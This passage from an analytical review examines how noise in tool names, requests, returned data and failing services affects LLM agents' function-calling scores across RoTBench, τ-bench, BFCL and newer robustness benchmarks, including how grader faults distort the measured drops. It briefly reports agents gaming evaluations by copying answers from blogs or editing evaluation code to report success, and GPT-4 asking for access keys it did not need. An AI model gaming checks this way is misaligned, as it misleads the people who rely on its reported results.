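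Unlike a meaningless name, a swapped name gives the model false information. A model that sees a tool called ABC can rely only on the description, and GPT-4's high score in Medium suggests that it could use descriptions well. But when a tool that runs code is called get_weather, a model that trusts the name will pick it for a weather request. GPT-4's estimated 40% suggests that it often trusted a plausible name over a description that contradicted it.

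Whenever a name conflicts with its description, RoTBench treats the description as correct. This is reasonable for a test, which needs one right answer, and the students mostly followed the rule. In a real tool list, the description could be the outdated part, and asking the developer might be better than choosing either. Ye and colleagues left inaccurate descriptions out of the benchmark because they considered a tool with one to be unusable. That is too strong, since a vague or partly outdated description may still be enough to identify the right tool.

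When the models chose the wrong tool, they seldom invented one. Ye and colleagues counted 23 tool hallucinations by GPT-4 across all levels. The term usually means calls to tools that don't exist. GPT-4 missed the correct tool in 230 of the 840 cases, so hallucinations account for about a tenth of its errors. NexusRaven-13B-v2 had none, though it missed the correct tool about 260 times. Agent software that only rejects unknown names would therefore not catch most of these errors, because a wrong tool that exists will run without raising an error.

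### The stage at which GPT-4 lost points

Because each score includes the one before it, dividing them separates the stages. Parameter identification divided by tool selection is the percentage of calls with the right parameters among those with the right tool. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) uses the same idea when it tests models on RoTBench, by scoring parameters only where the model chose the correct tool. For GPT-4 the results are:

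| Level | Right tool | Right parameters, given the right tool | Right values, given the right parameters | Whole call right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | 65% | 76% | 40% |
| Slight | 77% | 57% | 81% | 36% |
| Medium | 84% | 64% | 86% | 46% |
| Heavy | 60% | 55% | 77% | 25% |
| Union | 58% | 67% | 78% | 30% |

Multiplying the three stages gives the last column. In Clean, that is 0.80 × 0.65 × 0.76, or about 0.40.

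GPT-4's whole loss between Clean and Union came from tool selection. Its parameter identification score fell from 52.4% to 39.1%, but the division shows that once it had the right tool, it found the right parameters 67% of the time in Union, slightly more than the 65% in Clean. The values it filled in did not get worse either. A developer who wanted to recover the loss should therefore start with the tool names.

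In Heavy, GPT-4's success rate on parameters also fell, to 55%. This figure combines cases with altered tool names and cases with altered parameters. If the rate stayed at 65% when tool names were altered, it must have been about 49% when parameters were altered. Heavy's parameter changes are harsher than those in Slight and Medium because they include swapped names and extra required parameters. A model that leaves out one required parameter scores zero for the whole set. Even the students, who always had the right parameters in Clean when they had the right tool, did so only 93% of the time in Heavy.

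At the Slight level, GPT-4's score for choosing a tool was only three points lower than in Clean, while its score at the parameter stage fell by eight. Small spelling errors in parameter names therefore hurt its calls more than small spelling errors in tool names, although tool names matter more on average across all models and types of noise.

These percentages are hard to compare across levels because they refer to different requests. GPT-4 chose the right tool for 84 requests in Clean but only 61 in Union. If it mostly chose the wrong tool on requests with difficult parameters, the remaining requests were easier, and the altered parameter names may have done more harm than the 67% suggests. Ruling this out would require comparing only the requests for which GPT-4 chose the right tool at both levels.

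Not every model followed GPT-4's pattern in Union. When the models chose the right tool, GPT-3.5-turbo's success rate with parameters fell from 63% in Clean to 52% in Union, and NexusRaven-13B-v2's fell from 77% to 66%. ToolLLaMA-2-7B-v1 did better with parameters in Union, but it filled in the values correctly in 17 of 37 cases, compared with 30 of 48 in Clean. Still, all six models had their largest proportional loss at tool selection.

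### Two correct turns as a head start

On a first call, the model hasn't yet seen how any of the tools behave, so Ye and colleagues ran a second experiment with GPT-4. At each of the five levels, they supplied the first two turns and scored the model's third. Its content-filling score rose by 22.91 points on average, but its scores also varied more across the levels, with their standard deviation rising from 8.14 to 12.56 points. Ye and colleagues conclude that examples improve performance without making the model more robust.

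GPT-4's larger standard deviation in the third turn might suggest that it became less robust, but its scores also rose. Its mean content-filling score increased by 22.91 points, from 35.5% in the first turn to about 58.4% in the third. The standard deviation divided by the mean barely changed, going from 0.23 to 0.21. RoTBench's conclusion that robustness did not improve much is correct, but robustness did not get worse relative to the higher scores either.

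The standard deviation is also an imperfect measure of robustness here because it counts every difference between levels, including gains under noise such as GPT-4's higher score in Medium than in Clean. The drop from the Clean score and the share of it retained would measure the loss more directly.

It's also unclear how much of the gain came from the examples. The third call in a task may be easier than the first, since the model may already have data it needs, such as a location code from an earlier search. Still, GPT-4 completed more calls correctly with this head start, which matters to a user even if noise causes the same proportional loss. To improve robustness, Ye and colleagues proposed RoTTuning, which trains models on varied environments.

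Neither experiment lets the model see the result of its mistake and try again, a limitation that Ye and colleagues acknowledge. If a model calls predict_age and no tool has that name, agent software can return an error message listing the valid names, and the model may correct the call. If the model calls the wrong existing tool, the mistake is less obvious, and there may be no sign of it if the result looks plausible. The drop in RoTBench scores could therefore overstate the loss in completed tasks when errors are easy to notice. But a long task has many calls, and one unnoticed error may spoil the answer.

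## How much of a measured drop comes from the test itself?

RoTBench has enough cases to show that corrupted names made GPT-4 worse at choosing tools, but too few to measure the drop precisely. The size of the drop also depends on how the benchmark scores near misses and alters the names. Clean tests have faults too, many of which make agents look less capable than they are.

### Sampling error in 105 cases

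GPT-4 chose the right tool in 84 of 105 Clean cases and 61 of 105 Union cases, a drop of 21.9 points. If we treat the two sets of cases as separate random samples, the standard error of the drop is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 105 + 0.581 × 0.419 / 105) ≈ 0.062,

or 6.2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 10 to 34 points. On other requests of the same kind, GPT-4 might therefore lose about half as many points as it did here, or half as many again.

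Its drop in content filling, from 40.0% to 30.5%, could be due to chance, because the same calculation gives an interval from −3 to 22 points, which includes zero. The drop from Clean to Heavy is larger (14.8 points), and its interval of roughly 4 to 26 points excludes zero.

Ye and colleagues tested the content-filling scores with Welch's ANOVA, which checks whether several groups could share the same average, even if some vary more than others. For GPT-4, the probability of differences this large arising by chance was 0.0003. But the test doesn't show which levels differ, or whether noise raised or lowered the scores. GPT-4 scored highest at the Medium noise level and lowest at Heavy, so the largest difference is between two noisy levels.

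Welch's ANOVA also treats all cases as unrelated, although the same 105 requests appear at every level. Some requests are hard whatever the tools are called, which adds variation unrelated to noise. A paired test removes this variation by comparing each request with itself across levels. McNemar's test, for example, uses only the requests that GPT-4 got right in Clean but not in Union, or in Union but not in Clean, and checks whether the difference between the two counts could be due to chance.

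GPT-4 got 42 content-filling calls completely right in Clean and 32 in Union, so it must have lost 10 more requests (right in Clean, wrong in Union) than it gained (the reverse). If it lost 10 and gained none, the probability of a split this uneven by chance is 0.2%. If it lost 20 and gained 10, the probability is 10%. The published totals fit both cases, so telling them apart would require the results for each request. The totals are enough for tool selection, because the probability is below 1% even in the least favourable case, where GPT-4 lost 44 requests and gained 21.

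Pairing doesn't remove every source of chance. Ye and colleagues drew the corrupted names once and released them as fixed files, so all six models saw the same tool lists. An unusually confusing draw would have hurt all of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across six independent experiments. Drawing the names several times would show how much the scores depend on the draw.

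### Corrected names that count as errors

When the GPT models corrected a misspelt tool name at the Slight level, such as predOict_aTge to predict_age, RoTBench marked the call wrong because no tool had the corrected name. It also marked corrected parameter names wrong, as when GPT-4 changed ymbols to symbols.

Ye and colleagues attribute 14 of GPT-4's 48 tool selection errors at this level (29%) to such corrections. Counting them as correct raises its score from 77.1% to 83.8%, above its Clean score of 80.0%. The effect is larger for GPT-3.5-turbo, where corrections account for 29 of 86 errors. Counting those as correct shrinks its drop relative to Clean from 16 points to 2. Misspelt names therefore did little to stop either model from recognising the right tool, but the models sometimes corrected the spelling.

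It's still fair to call this a failure in RoTBench's setting, because the instructions told the models to use one of the listed tools, and a program that looks up tools by exact name can't run predict_age. The crash described in the first section, where a model passed a user's typo into a tool name, shows that some agent software handles unknown names badly.

But agent software can easily prevent failures caused by unlisted tool names. It can return an error with the valid names, run the listed tool whose name is closest, or restrict the model's output to listed names. Under that restriction, a model that starts to write predict_age would have to finish with a listed name, most likely predOict_aTge, although it could still end up with the wrong tool if two names begin alike. In RoTBench the models wrote the name as free text and had no second attempt, so the Slight scores reflect both the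 model and the lack of these safeguards in the software.

Name correction can't explain most of GPT-4's drop in Union. When GPT-4 corrects a tool's name, it calls a tool that doesn't exist, and it made only 23 such calls across all levels. Of these, 14 were at the Slight level, so at most 9 were in Union. Even if all 9 were name corrections, counting them as correct would raise GPT-4's Union score only to 66.7%, 13 points below Clean.

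### How realistic are the altered names?

Ye and colleagues say that each type of noise imitates something that happens in practice, but they did not measure how often it happens. Developers do misspell tool names, but they would rarely misspell half the names in a list. Random strings resemble the internal codes that some companies use as tool names. It is harder to imagine how a name could be reversed by accident.

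The complete shuffle in Heavy is the least realistic change and caused the largest drop. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) describe more ordinary reasons for names to change, such as catalogues that combine tools from several servers and suppliers that revise their schemas. These may leave a few names outdated or ambiguous, but they are unlikely to swap every name in a list. Heavy is therefore a stress test, and its scores don't predict how often an agent will fail with an ordinary catalogue.

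RoTBench's rule that a tool's description outranks its name when they conflict suits some cases better than others. The two usually agree, and then choosing by name is quick and correct. In Heavy's shuffled lists, names and descriptions conflict throughout, so a careful reader can tell that the names are useless, and it's reasonable to count trusting one as an error.

However, a model that cautiously used the available tool for asking the user a question to check a conflict would get no points, because RoTBench scores only the first call. Ye and colleagues note that in application manipulation, GPT-4 kept asking for access keys it did not need, so some of its low scores there may reflect unnecessary questions.

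Some dependence on names is reliance on exact words rather than a judgment about conflicting information. Tajdini and colleagues tested AgentLM-7B, a model trained on records of agents at work, in a simulated online shop with two actions called "search" and "click". Its score fell from 78.9 to 5.5 when they renamed "search" to "find" and "click" to "press". The new names are accurate, so the model had depended on the exact words. It scored zero when they swapped the two original names.

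### Re-tests with neutral names and newer models

In October 2026, Tajdini and colleagues also re-ran RoTBench with newer models and neutral tool names such as function_01. They gave every tool in the clean list a neutral name, then applied RoTBench's noise to those names. The reverse order would have removed most of the noise, because a misspelt tool would have received the same neutral name as the original. The table gives content-filling scores for two models as Qwen released them.

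| Model | Names | Clean | Slight | Medium | Heavy | Union | All noisy levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | original | 39.0% | 37.1% | 38.1% | 21.4% | 28.6% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | neutral | 33.3% | 31.4% | 32.9% | 31.4% | 32.4% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | original | 53.3% | 41.9% | 38.1% | 32.9% | 28.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | neutral | 42.9% | 37.1% | 26.7% | 43.3% | 34.3% | 35.5% |

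Neutral names almost eliminated the drop from Clean to Heavy. For Qwen3.5-4B, the drop went from 20 points to zero, but half of that change came from a lower Clean score. Across all noisy levels together, neither model completed noticeably more calls with neutral names, so judging by the drop alone would overstate their gain in robustness.

These figures fit Tajdini and colleagues' explanation for Heavy. Shuffling names that mean nothing can't mislead a model, so it has to choose by description, but it also loses the help of accurate names in Clean. This fit supports the earlier estimate that much of Heavy's damage comes from names that give false information. The explanation doesn't account for Qwen3.5-4B's score of only 26.7% in Medium with neutral names. The model may have trouble copying a string such as 10_noitcnuf, which is function_01 reversed.

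The individual scores are uncertain by up to 9.5 points either way, but the pattern recurs across models. Tajdini and colleagues tested ten versions of Qwen models, eight of which they had trained further. With neutral names, all ten scored higher in Heavy and Union, and nine scored lower in Clean. The models are related and answered the same requests, so these results are not independent.

Qwen3.5-4B also shows that newer models can still lose a lot. With original names, it lost 25 points from Clean to Union, with an interval of about 12 to 38 points. It is a small model, though, and the results for larger models in *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments* are less consistent. The table shows that paper's 2025 scores, with the 2024 scores of GPT-3.5-turbo for comparison.

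| Model | Tool selection, Clean → Union | Content filling, Clean → Union |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.7% → 74.3% | 31.4% → 30.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.1% → 47.6% | 25.7% → 19.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.5% → 49.5% | 30.5% → 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% → 44.8% | 18.1% → 27.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 2025 test | 75.2% → 56.2% | 19.0% → 16.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 2024 test | 75.2% → 53.3% | 30.5% → 18.1% |

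GPT-4o's tool selection dropped about half as much as GPT-4's, and its content filling hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4 did better with noise than without it, although gains of this size could be due to chance.

Claude's Clean score is probably a poor measure of its ability to choose tools. Claude selected the labelled tool less than half as often as GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older model. Yet it had the highest τ-bench score in the same paper, 50% compared with 15% for GPT-3.5-turbo. When it chose the labelled tool, it had the right parameters 92% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-4o. Claude may have started with a question or another sensible step that the answer key doesn't include, or it may have written its calls in a form that the parser didn't handle. Readers can't tell these cases from wrong choices using the published scores.

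Models that reason at length before acting may be especially affected. Averaged over the five levels, Qwen3-32B chose the right tool 73% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 54% with it on, although reasoning raised its τ-bench score. The paper suggests that the reasoning mode was trained mainly for mathematics and is poorly suited to simple tool use. That is plausible, but a score based on the first call would also fall if reasoning led the model to take a different first step.

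Changes unrelated to noise lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's Clean content-filling score by 11 points between the 2024 and 2025 tests, almost as much as the 12 points it lost to noise in 2024. In 2025 it lost 3 points to noise. Its Clean tool selection score was the same in both years. The 2024 test used the ReAct format and the 2025 test used each model's own chat template. The model behind the name may also have changed.

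### Faults in the clean answer key

Clean benchmarks have errors too, and these can make agents look worse than they are. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26 tasks in their main analysis. Accuracy was significantly higher on these tasks than on the full set. The agents' stated confidence also matched their results better, as one would expect if the faulty key had been marking confident, correct work as wrong. The 26 tasks may also be easier, which could explain some of the rise in accuracy.

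Robustness did not reliably improve on the verified tasks. Simple arithmetic shows why this is possible. Suppose a grader wrongly fails a share α of successful runs and wrongly passes a share β of failed ones, at the same rates with and without noise. Then

measured drop = (1 − α − β) × true drop.

If an agent's true success rate falls from 90% to 60%, and the grader wrongly fails 10% of successes and wrongly passes 10% of failures, the measured drop is 24 points instead of 30. In a more extreme case, the answer key would fail every agent on 48% of tasks, the share that Cuadron and colleagues found faulty. The scores would then be 47% and 31%, a drop of 16 points, but the agent would still retain 67% of its original score. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by this retention rate, which would explain why removing faulty tasks raised accuracy without reliably changing robustness.

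Grading errors that occur equally in the clean and noisy environments make the drop look smaller, so a faulty answer key may cause both a low clean score and a small drop. Errors that occur only with noise, such as RoTBench's treatment of corrected names, can make the drop look larger.

Log analysis, or reading the record of what an agent did, can reveal such problems. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied it to the airline part of τ-bench and concluded that the benchmark had understated the pass^5 of leading agents by nearly 50% because of task errors and ambiguities. Pass^5 is sensitive to ambiguous tasks because it requires success on all five runs, so an agent whose interpretation matches the answer key on only four runs still fails the task.

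Kirgis and colleagues also collected examples from other benchmarks, where errors made some scores too low and others too high. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents have also scored too high by finding answers in online blogs, reading a later version of the code they were supposed to fix, or changing the evaluation code so that it reported success. Clean scores can therefore overstate capability as well as reliability.

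A benchmark's own reference solutions can fail its tests. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for building and checking graders, reports running the reference solutions for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In that setup, the reference solution failed the official tests on 22 of 66 tasks, so an agent that reproduced it exactly would also have failed.

### The 2026 audit of four benchmarks

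The widest check of graders for tool use is *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, July 2026). Three experts reviewed 496 runs from four benchmarks and decided whether the agent had done what the user asked. They saw the request, every tool call and result, any changes to the data, and the final answer, and they resolved disagreements among themselves by discussion. Their final judgment differed from the official verdict in 92 runs, or 18.5%.

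| Benchmark | Grader | Agent | Runs | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | program, with checks on the final message | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | language model | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL, version 4 | program | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | language model | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

Some wrong verdicts favoured the agent, so these rates are not the amounts by which scores were too low. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the grader failed eight successful runs and passed three unsuccessful ones. Correcting all 11 would raise the score by 4.5 points.

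In one wrongly failed run, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708, but the grader searched the answer for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. Vaghasiya and colleagues present this flight task as a retail task, so it's unclear whether it belongs among the 112 runs. In a wrongly passed run, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without making the returns. The database was unchanged, and the grader had no check that required a return, so the run passed.

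BFCL's scoring errors in longer tasks often came from comparing irrelevant details. The scoring program compares the final state of a simulated system with the expected one, so a difference in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request can fail a run. The program can also stop a run before the agent has corrected an earlier mistake.

The audit is good evidence that wrong verdicts are common, but weaker evidence of their exact rates. It used one agent per benchmark, and another agent might trigger different faults. The review took 89 hours, or 10.8 minutes per run, which is under four minutes per expert if all three read every run. Vaghasiya and colleagues also present their own benchmark as an improvement, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

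In 23 runs of LiveMCPBench with the same agent and settings, scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The agent's behavior varied between runs, and so did the grading, because a language model writes new criteria for each task every time. If a clean score and a noisy score each come from a single run, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 7.6 points, so a drop of almost 15 points could occur by chance even if the noise had no effect.

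### When noise exposes a fault in the grader

A grader that works well on clean tasks may score agents wrongly once researchers add noise. *Veritas* identified 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench whose reference solutions never change the database. In many of these tasks, the right response is presumably to refuse a request that the policy forbids. An agent that gives up after a timeout also leaves the database unchanged, so it may pass unless another check catches it. The measured drop would then understate how much timeouts harm the service.

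Tajdini and colleagues found a different problem in BFCL's released checker. For tasks that originally have one tool, the checker compares the model's call with the first tool in the list. If researchers put a decoy first, the checker can reject a correct call and accept a call to the decoy. It has a similar fault when two tools share a name. Tajdini and colleagues changed the checker to look for the tool named in the answer key before they measured any drop. With the original checker, a model's score could drop when decoys were added even if it made the right call every time.

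## Which kinds of noise hurt newer models most?

In RoTBench, misleading tool names hurt models most, but the benchmark altered only tool names and parameters, so it could not show whether a vague request, a wrong value in the returned data or a failing service would have hurt them more. Three later studies cover these faults. In the widest comparison, faulty returned data lowered newer models' scores by about eight times as many points as changes to the tool list did.

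### Three studies and two meanings of "observation"

*On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025) tested nine models on 200 BFCL tasks. It either rephrased the request or added about three similar tools to each task's list.

ToolRobustBench, which Zheng and colleagues published in August 2026, covers all four entry points: the tool list, the request, the returned data and the running service. They applied 14 kinds of change at three strengths and tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. With the clean runs, this gives 15,456 cases, but they repeat the same 48 tasks, three for each of 16 tools, under every kind of noise.

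Zhou and colleagues built AgentRobustBench by applying 22 kinds of change to 199 tasks from five benchmarks, including ToolEyes and RoTBench. An earlier version of the paper, *When Simulation Lies*, calls the benchmark RobustBench-TC. They tested OpenAI's o4-mini and 20 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They link every change to a bug report or a published study, which shows that such failures happen but not how often. Some of these sources don't closely match the change. For decoy tools that share a name with the right tool, the bug report describes agent software freezing, not a model choosing the wrong tool.

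AgentRobustBench sorts its changes into four components:

- Observation is the text that the model reads before it acts. The changes are typing errors in the request, a rephrased request, and reworded descriptions of tools or parameters.
- Action is the set of tools on offer. The changes add a decoy with the same name as the right tool, or tools with similar functions.
- Reward is the information that helps a model choose between near-identical tools, such as cost and response time. The changes make the names or descriptions misleading.
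- Transition is what happens after a call. The model's first call returns an error message, and the model then gets another turn.

In ToolRobustBench, "observation" means the data that a tool returns. AgentRobustBench hardly tests this, because its error messages contain no data. One paper can therefore report a small loss from observation noise and the other a very large one without contradicting each other. The table sorts their results by where the noise enters and gives the average drop across models.

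| Where the noise enters | ToolRobustBench | AgentRobustBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | 6 points | under 1 (reworded descriptions), 15 (added tools), 41 (misleading information) |
| Request | 21 points | 2 (rephrasing), 8 (typing errors) |
| Returned data | 52 points | not tested |
| Running service | 29 points | 29 points |

Zhou and colleagues report losses of under 5 percentage points for observation noise, 10–20 for action, about 30 for transition and about 40 for reward. The average clean score was only 66%, so a drop of 41 points leaves the models with 38% of their clean score.

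### Rephrased, misspelt and confusing requests

Rephrasing seemed to do serious harm in the 2025 study. The models' scores dropped by 7 to 17.5 points, or about 14 on average. (This leaves out Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose published scores repeat those of GPT-4o mini and don't match the percentages printed beside them.)

Most of this drop probably came from the answer key. One request was for the humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the key accepted "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL" as the location. When the request was rephrased with "Miami,FL", the models entered "Miami, FL" and were marked wrong. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found that 70–90% of the errors were mismatched parameter values, and they attribute most of the failures to this strict matching. If these mismatches explain the same share of the drop, rephrasing itself lowered scores by only about 1 to 4 points. This estimate is rough because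 some of the mismatched values may have been real mistakes.

AgentRobustBench supports the low estimate. Zhou and colleagues had a model rephrase requests and told it not to change places, names, numbers or dates. The average drop was 2 points. The tasks and models differ, but we would expect this result if the spelling of names had caused most of the earlier loss.

Typing errors lowered scores more, by about 8 points on average and 13 for LoopTool-8B. The average loss for the observation component is small because it also includes reworded descriptions, which had almost no effect. Some of the loss from typing errors may again come from strict matching. In one request, a typing error turned the name John into "Jonh", and a model that copied it would enter the wrong value.

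ToolRobustBench makes requests harder to understand by making them indirect or vague, adding distracting details, or including conflicting instructions. Average success was 96% with light changes and 49% with heavy ones. A heavy change can contradict an earlier instruction, but the benchmark still expects one particular call. A model would therefore fail the task if it asked which instruction to follow, as a person might reasonably do.

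### Extra tools and misleading descriptions

Adding similar tools lowered scores by 1 to 7.5 points in the 2025 study, or 3.5 on average, again leaving out Claude 3.5 Haiku. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor describe the failures as real errors, mainly wrong tools and wrong parameters, rather than a result of strict matching. Some may still be harmless. When asked about Manchester United's league position, one agent requested the whole Premier League table instead of the team's rank. The checker rejected this call, although the table would have contained the answer.

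In AgentRobustBench, adding similar tools lowered scores by about 9 points, and adding decoys with the same name lowered them by about 17. A newer paper, *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026), tested Qwen3.5-9B with outdated examples in tool descriptions, renamed parameters and unneeded tools. When the researchers tested these changes separately on a set of dialogue tasks, the unneeded tools caused most of the drop in performance. But these tasks originally list only one tool, so the model didn't have to choose between tools until the researchers added another.

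With all three changes together, Qwen3.5-9B failed 45 BFCL tasks that it had previously solved. All 45 new calls were invalid or incomplete, so a program could detect the error before running the call. The extra tools therefore didn't simply lead the model to make plausible but wrong calls.

The largest loss in AgentRobustBench came from misleading information about the tools, but part of that loss is due to the answer key. In two of the six kinds of change, Zhou and colleagues add a tool with an abbreviated name and make it the new correct answer. For example, when a user asks for the capital of Brazil, the right tool in the clean version is country_info.capital. The noisy version still lists this tool, but only cou_info.cap counts as correct. The published request contains nothing about cost or speed, so it's hard to see why calling the original tool should be a mistake.

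The models averaged 11% on these two kinds of change and 36% on the other four. Without the abbreviated names, the average drop shrinks from 41 to 31 points, and o4-mini's drop shrinks from 33 to 13. Misleading information still does substantial harm to the smaller models, but less than the headline figure suggests. Some of the remaining drop may come from comparing different sets of tasks (see the first section).

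### Bad data and failing services

All seven models in ToolRobustBench did worst with noisy tool output. Their success rates ranged from 92.7% to 100% without noise but averaged 45.5% with noisy output, where the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 56.8%. The averages at each noise strength show that this result doesn't depend on the most extreme cases.

| Where the noise enters | Light | Medium | Heavy | Average |
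|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | 99.5% | 91.9% | 84.1% | 91.8% |
| User intent | 95.8% | 86.6% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
| Runtime | 95.4% | 60.3% | 50.6% | 68.8% |
| Tool output | 62.0% | 52.8% | 21.6% | 45.5% |

Light changes to the output did more damage than heavy changes to the tool interface. The strengths of the two kinds of change are not on a common scale, since nobody can say how many altered names equal one missing field, but the difference in damage is large enough to make this ranking convincing within this benchmark.

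Zheng and colleagues change the output in four ways: they rename or rearrange fields, remove evidence, insert wrong or outdated values, or add competing results. The model has to recover the answer that the clean output would have given.

Removing evidence was by far the hardest kind of noise, with 14% success, and some of these tasks may be impossible. In the heavy version, the seven models together solved only 1 of 48 tasks, and a human annotator judged that the returned data allowed at least a partial answer in only 7 of 20 cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the failures do not come from systematically unrecoverable tasks. This is fair for the light version, where the annotator could recover something in all 20 cases but the models together solved only 23 of 48 tasks. It's much less convincing for the heavy version, where an honest agent would often have to say that the data is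 missing.

Leaving out the removed-evidence tasks raises the average for tool output from 45.5% to about 56%. That is still the lowest of the four, so impossible tasks don't explain why tool output came last.

Failures of the running service also caused large losses in both 2026 benchmarks. The matching 29-point drops are a coincidence, because the benchmarks measure different things. ToolRobustBench scores the model's report on the failure as well as its final result. The models judged correctly whether to retry 95% of the time but gave the right final result only 74% of the time, so poor judgment about retrying isn't the main reason for their low scores.

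AgentRobustBench gives credit only if the model makes a correct call after the error. Average scores were 52% after an unreadable response, 51% after a timeout, 43% after a server error and 36% after a response in the wrong structure. They were much lower after a message that the user had exceeded the rate limit (23%) or that the credentials were invalid or expired (17%).

These last two scores are poor evidence of weakness. ToolRobustBench normally counts not retrying as the right response when permission is denied, so the same behavior could pass ToolRobustBench and fail AgentRobustBench. It is also doubtful that an agent should retry immediately after a rate limit. Without these two errors, the average drop in AgentRobustBench is about 21 points instead of 29, which is still substantial.

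### Tracing a failure to its earliest stage

Noise that affects one step of a tool call can cause an error that appears at another. Suppose two weather tools look alike, and a model calls get_temperature instead of get_weather. The recorded error may be a wrong argument, even though the arguments suit the tool the model chose. A developer who reads only that error might try to improve how the model fills in parameters rather than how it chooses tools.

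ToolRobustBench uses fixed rules to find the earlier mistake:

1. The scorer checks whether there is a call, whether its format is valid, whether the tool exists and is the right one, whether the required arguments are present and correct, and whether the final step succeeds. This gives the visible error.
2. It compares the visible error with the errors that Zheng and colleagues expect from that kind of noise.
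3. If the error is a known side effect of an earlier mistake, the scorer moves back to the earliest stage that could have caused it.

About 90% of failures on noisy requests were traced to the choice of tool. Zheng and colleagues tested this diagnosis on 30 such tasks by telling GPT-5.4 mini to reason step by step about the parameters. The model solved 21 tasks without this instruction and 21 with it, as we would expect if the main problem was choosing the tool.

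The rules are partly circular, because they use the kind of noise to decide which earlier causes are possible. Zheng and colleagues also examined 98 failures to see whether correcting the traced mistake would have rescued the task. It would have in 71 cases, but 48 of these had only one error, so there was nothing to trace. The 28 failures in which one mistake seemed to have caused others are more informative, and the correction would have worked in 23 of them. It would not have rescued any of the 22 tasks with several independent errors.

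### Two kinds of noise at once

Real systems can have more than one fault at a time. Zheng and colleagues tested five pairs of changes from different parts of the process, such as similar tools combined with competing results. At medium strength, the models solved 45% of these tasks on average, compared with 62% with only the more harmful change in each pair. At heavy strength, they solved 20%, compared with 29%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that tests of single faults can't predict the effect of a combination.

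The comparison makes this conclusion look stronger than it is. Two faults should usually do more harm than one, even if neither makes the other worse. If they act independently, the expected success rate is roughly

success with fault A × success with fault B / clean success.

Using the published averages, this gives about 56% at medium strength and 22% at heavy strength. The models did clearly worse than that at medium strength, but at heavy strength the formula is close to the actual 20%. (It is only approximate, because it uses averages over all the pairs.)

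Individual pairs are harder to predict. Combining competing results with either similar tools or a contradictory request caused the most extra harm. In both cases, the right choice is unclear before the call, and the data returned is ambiguous. But when abstract tool descriptions were combined with a distracting request at heavy strength, the models scored 11 points higher than with the more harmful change alone. Each model was tested on only 16 tasks per pair, so the choice of tasks may explain part of this result. Developers who expect a particular combination should still test it directly.

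A low starting score can also hide an interaction between two kinds of noise. Zhou and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter model on misleading tool information, with and without typing errors in the request. It scored 6.9% both times. That score was already so low that typing errors could hardly reduce it further, so the result doesn't show that they were harmless.

### Are corrupted names still the main weakness?

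Altered names are no longer the main weakness of the larger recent models. In ToolRobustBench, the models succeeded 93% of the time when only the tool names changed, about 5 points below their clean average. In the earlier RoTBench, GPT-4's tool-selection score fell by 22 points between the Clean and Union levels. The remaining loss may be easy to repair. When Zheng and colleagues put familiar aliases next to the altered names in 30 tasks with changed tool interfaces, GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 21 to 30.

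However, these tests are milder than RoTBench's worst level. ToolRobustBench doesn't swap the tools' names, the change that hurt GPT-4 most in RoTBench, so the high score on ToolRobustBench doesn't show that newer models would handle swapped names.

AgentRobustBench provides some evidence that misleading names still hurt smaller models. Some decoys have names that end in a suggestive word such as "_Fast" or "_Budget", while others end in a neutral "_1". The models averaged 31% with the suggestive endings and 41% with the neutral ones. For o4-mini, the suggestive endings made no clear difference (59% compared with 56%). The published examples of the suggestive kind also show the neutral ending, so the two groups may be less distinct than their labels imply.

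The results suggest that models now handle unfamiliar names fairly well but still rely on false or incomplete information, such as a misleading name or a wrong value in a tool's output. None of the three studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the remaining losses may have changed.

The two problems also need different precautions. A developer can check a tool's name before deploying an agent. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor chose to study requests and added tools partly because developers usually control tool names. Returned data can be wrong on any call, so checking it once in advance is not enough.

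## Why do agents fail when the task can still be solved?

Some of ToolRobustBench's hardest tasks may have been impossible to solve. ToolBench-X, published in June 2026, by contrast leaves a verified way to reach the correct answer in every task. When an agent fails, it has either misjudged the fault or understood it and responded badly.

### Five faults, each with a way to recover

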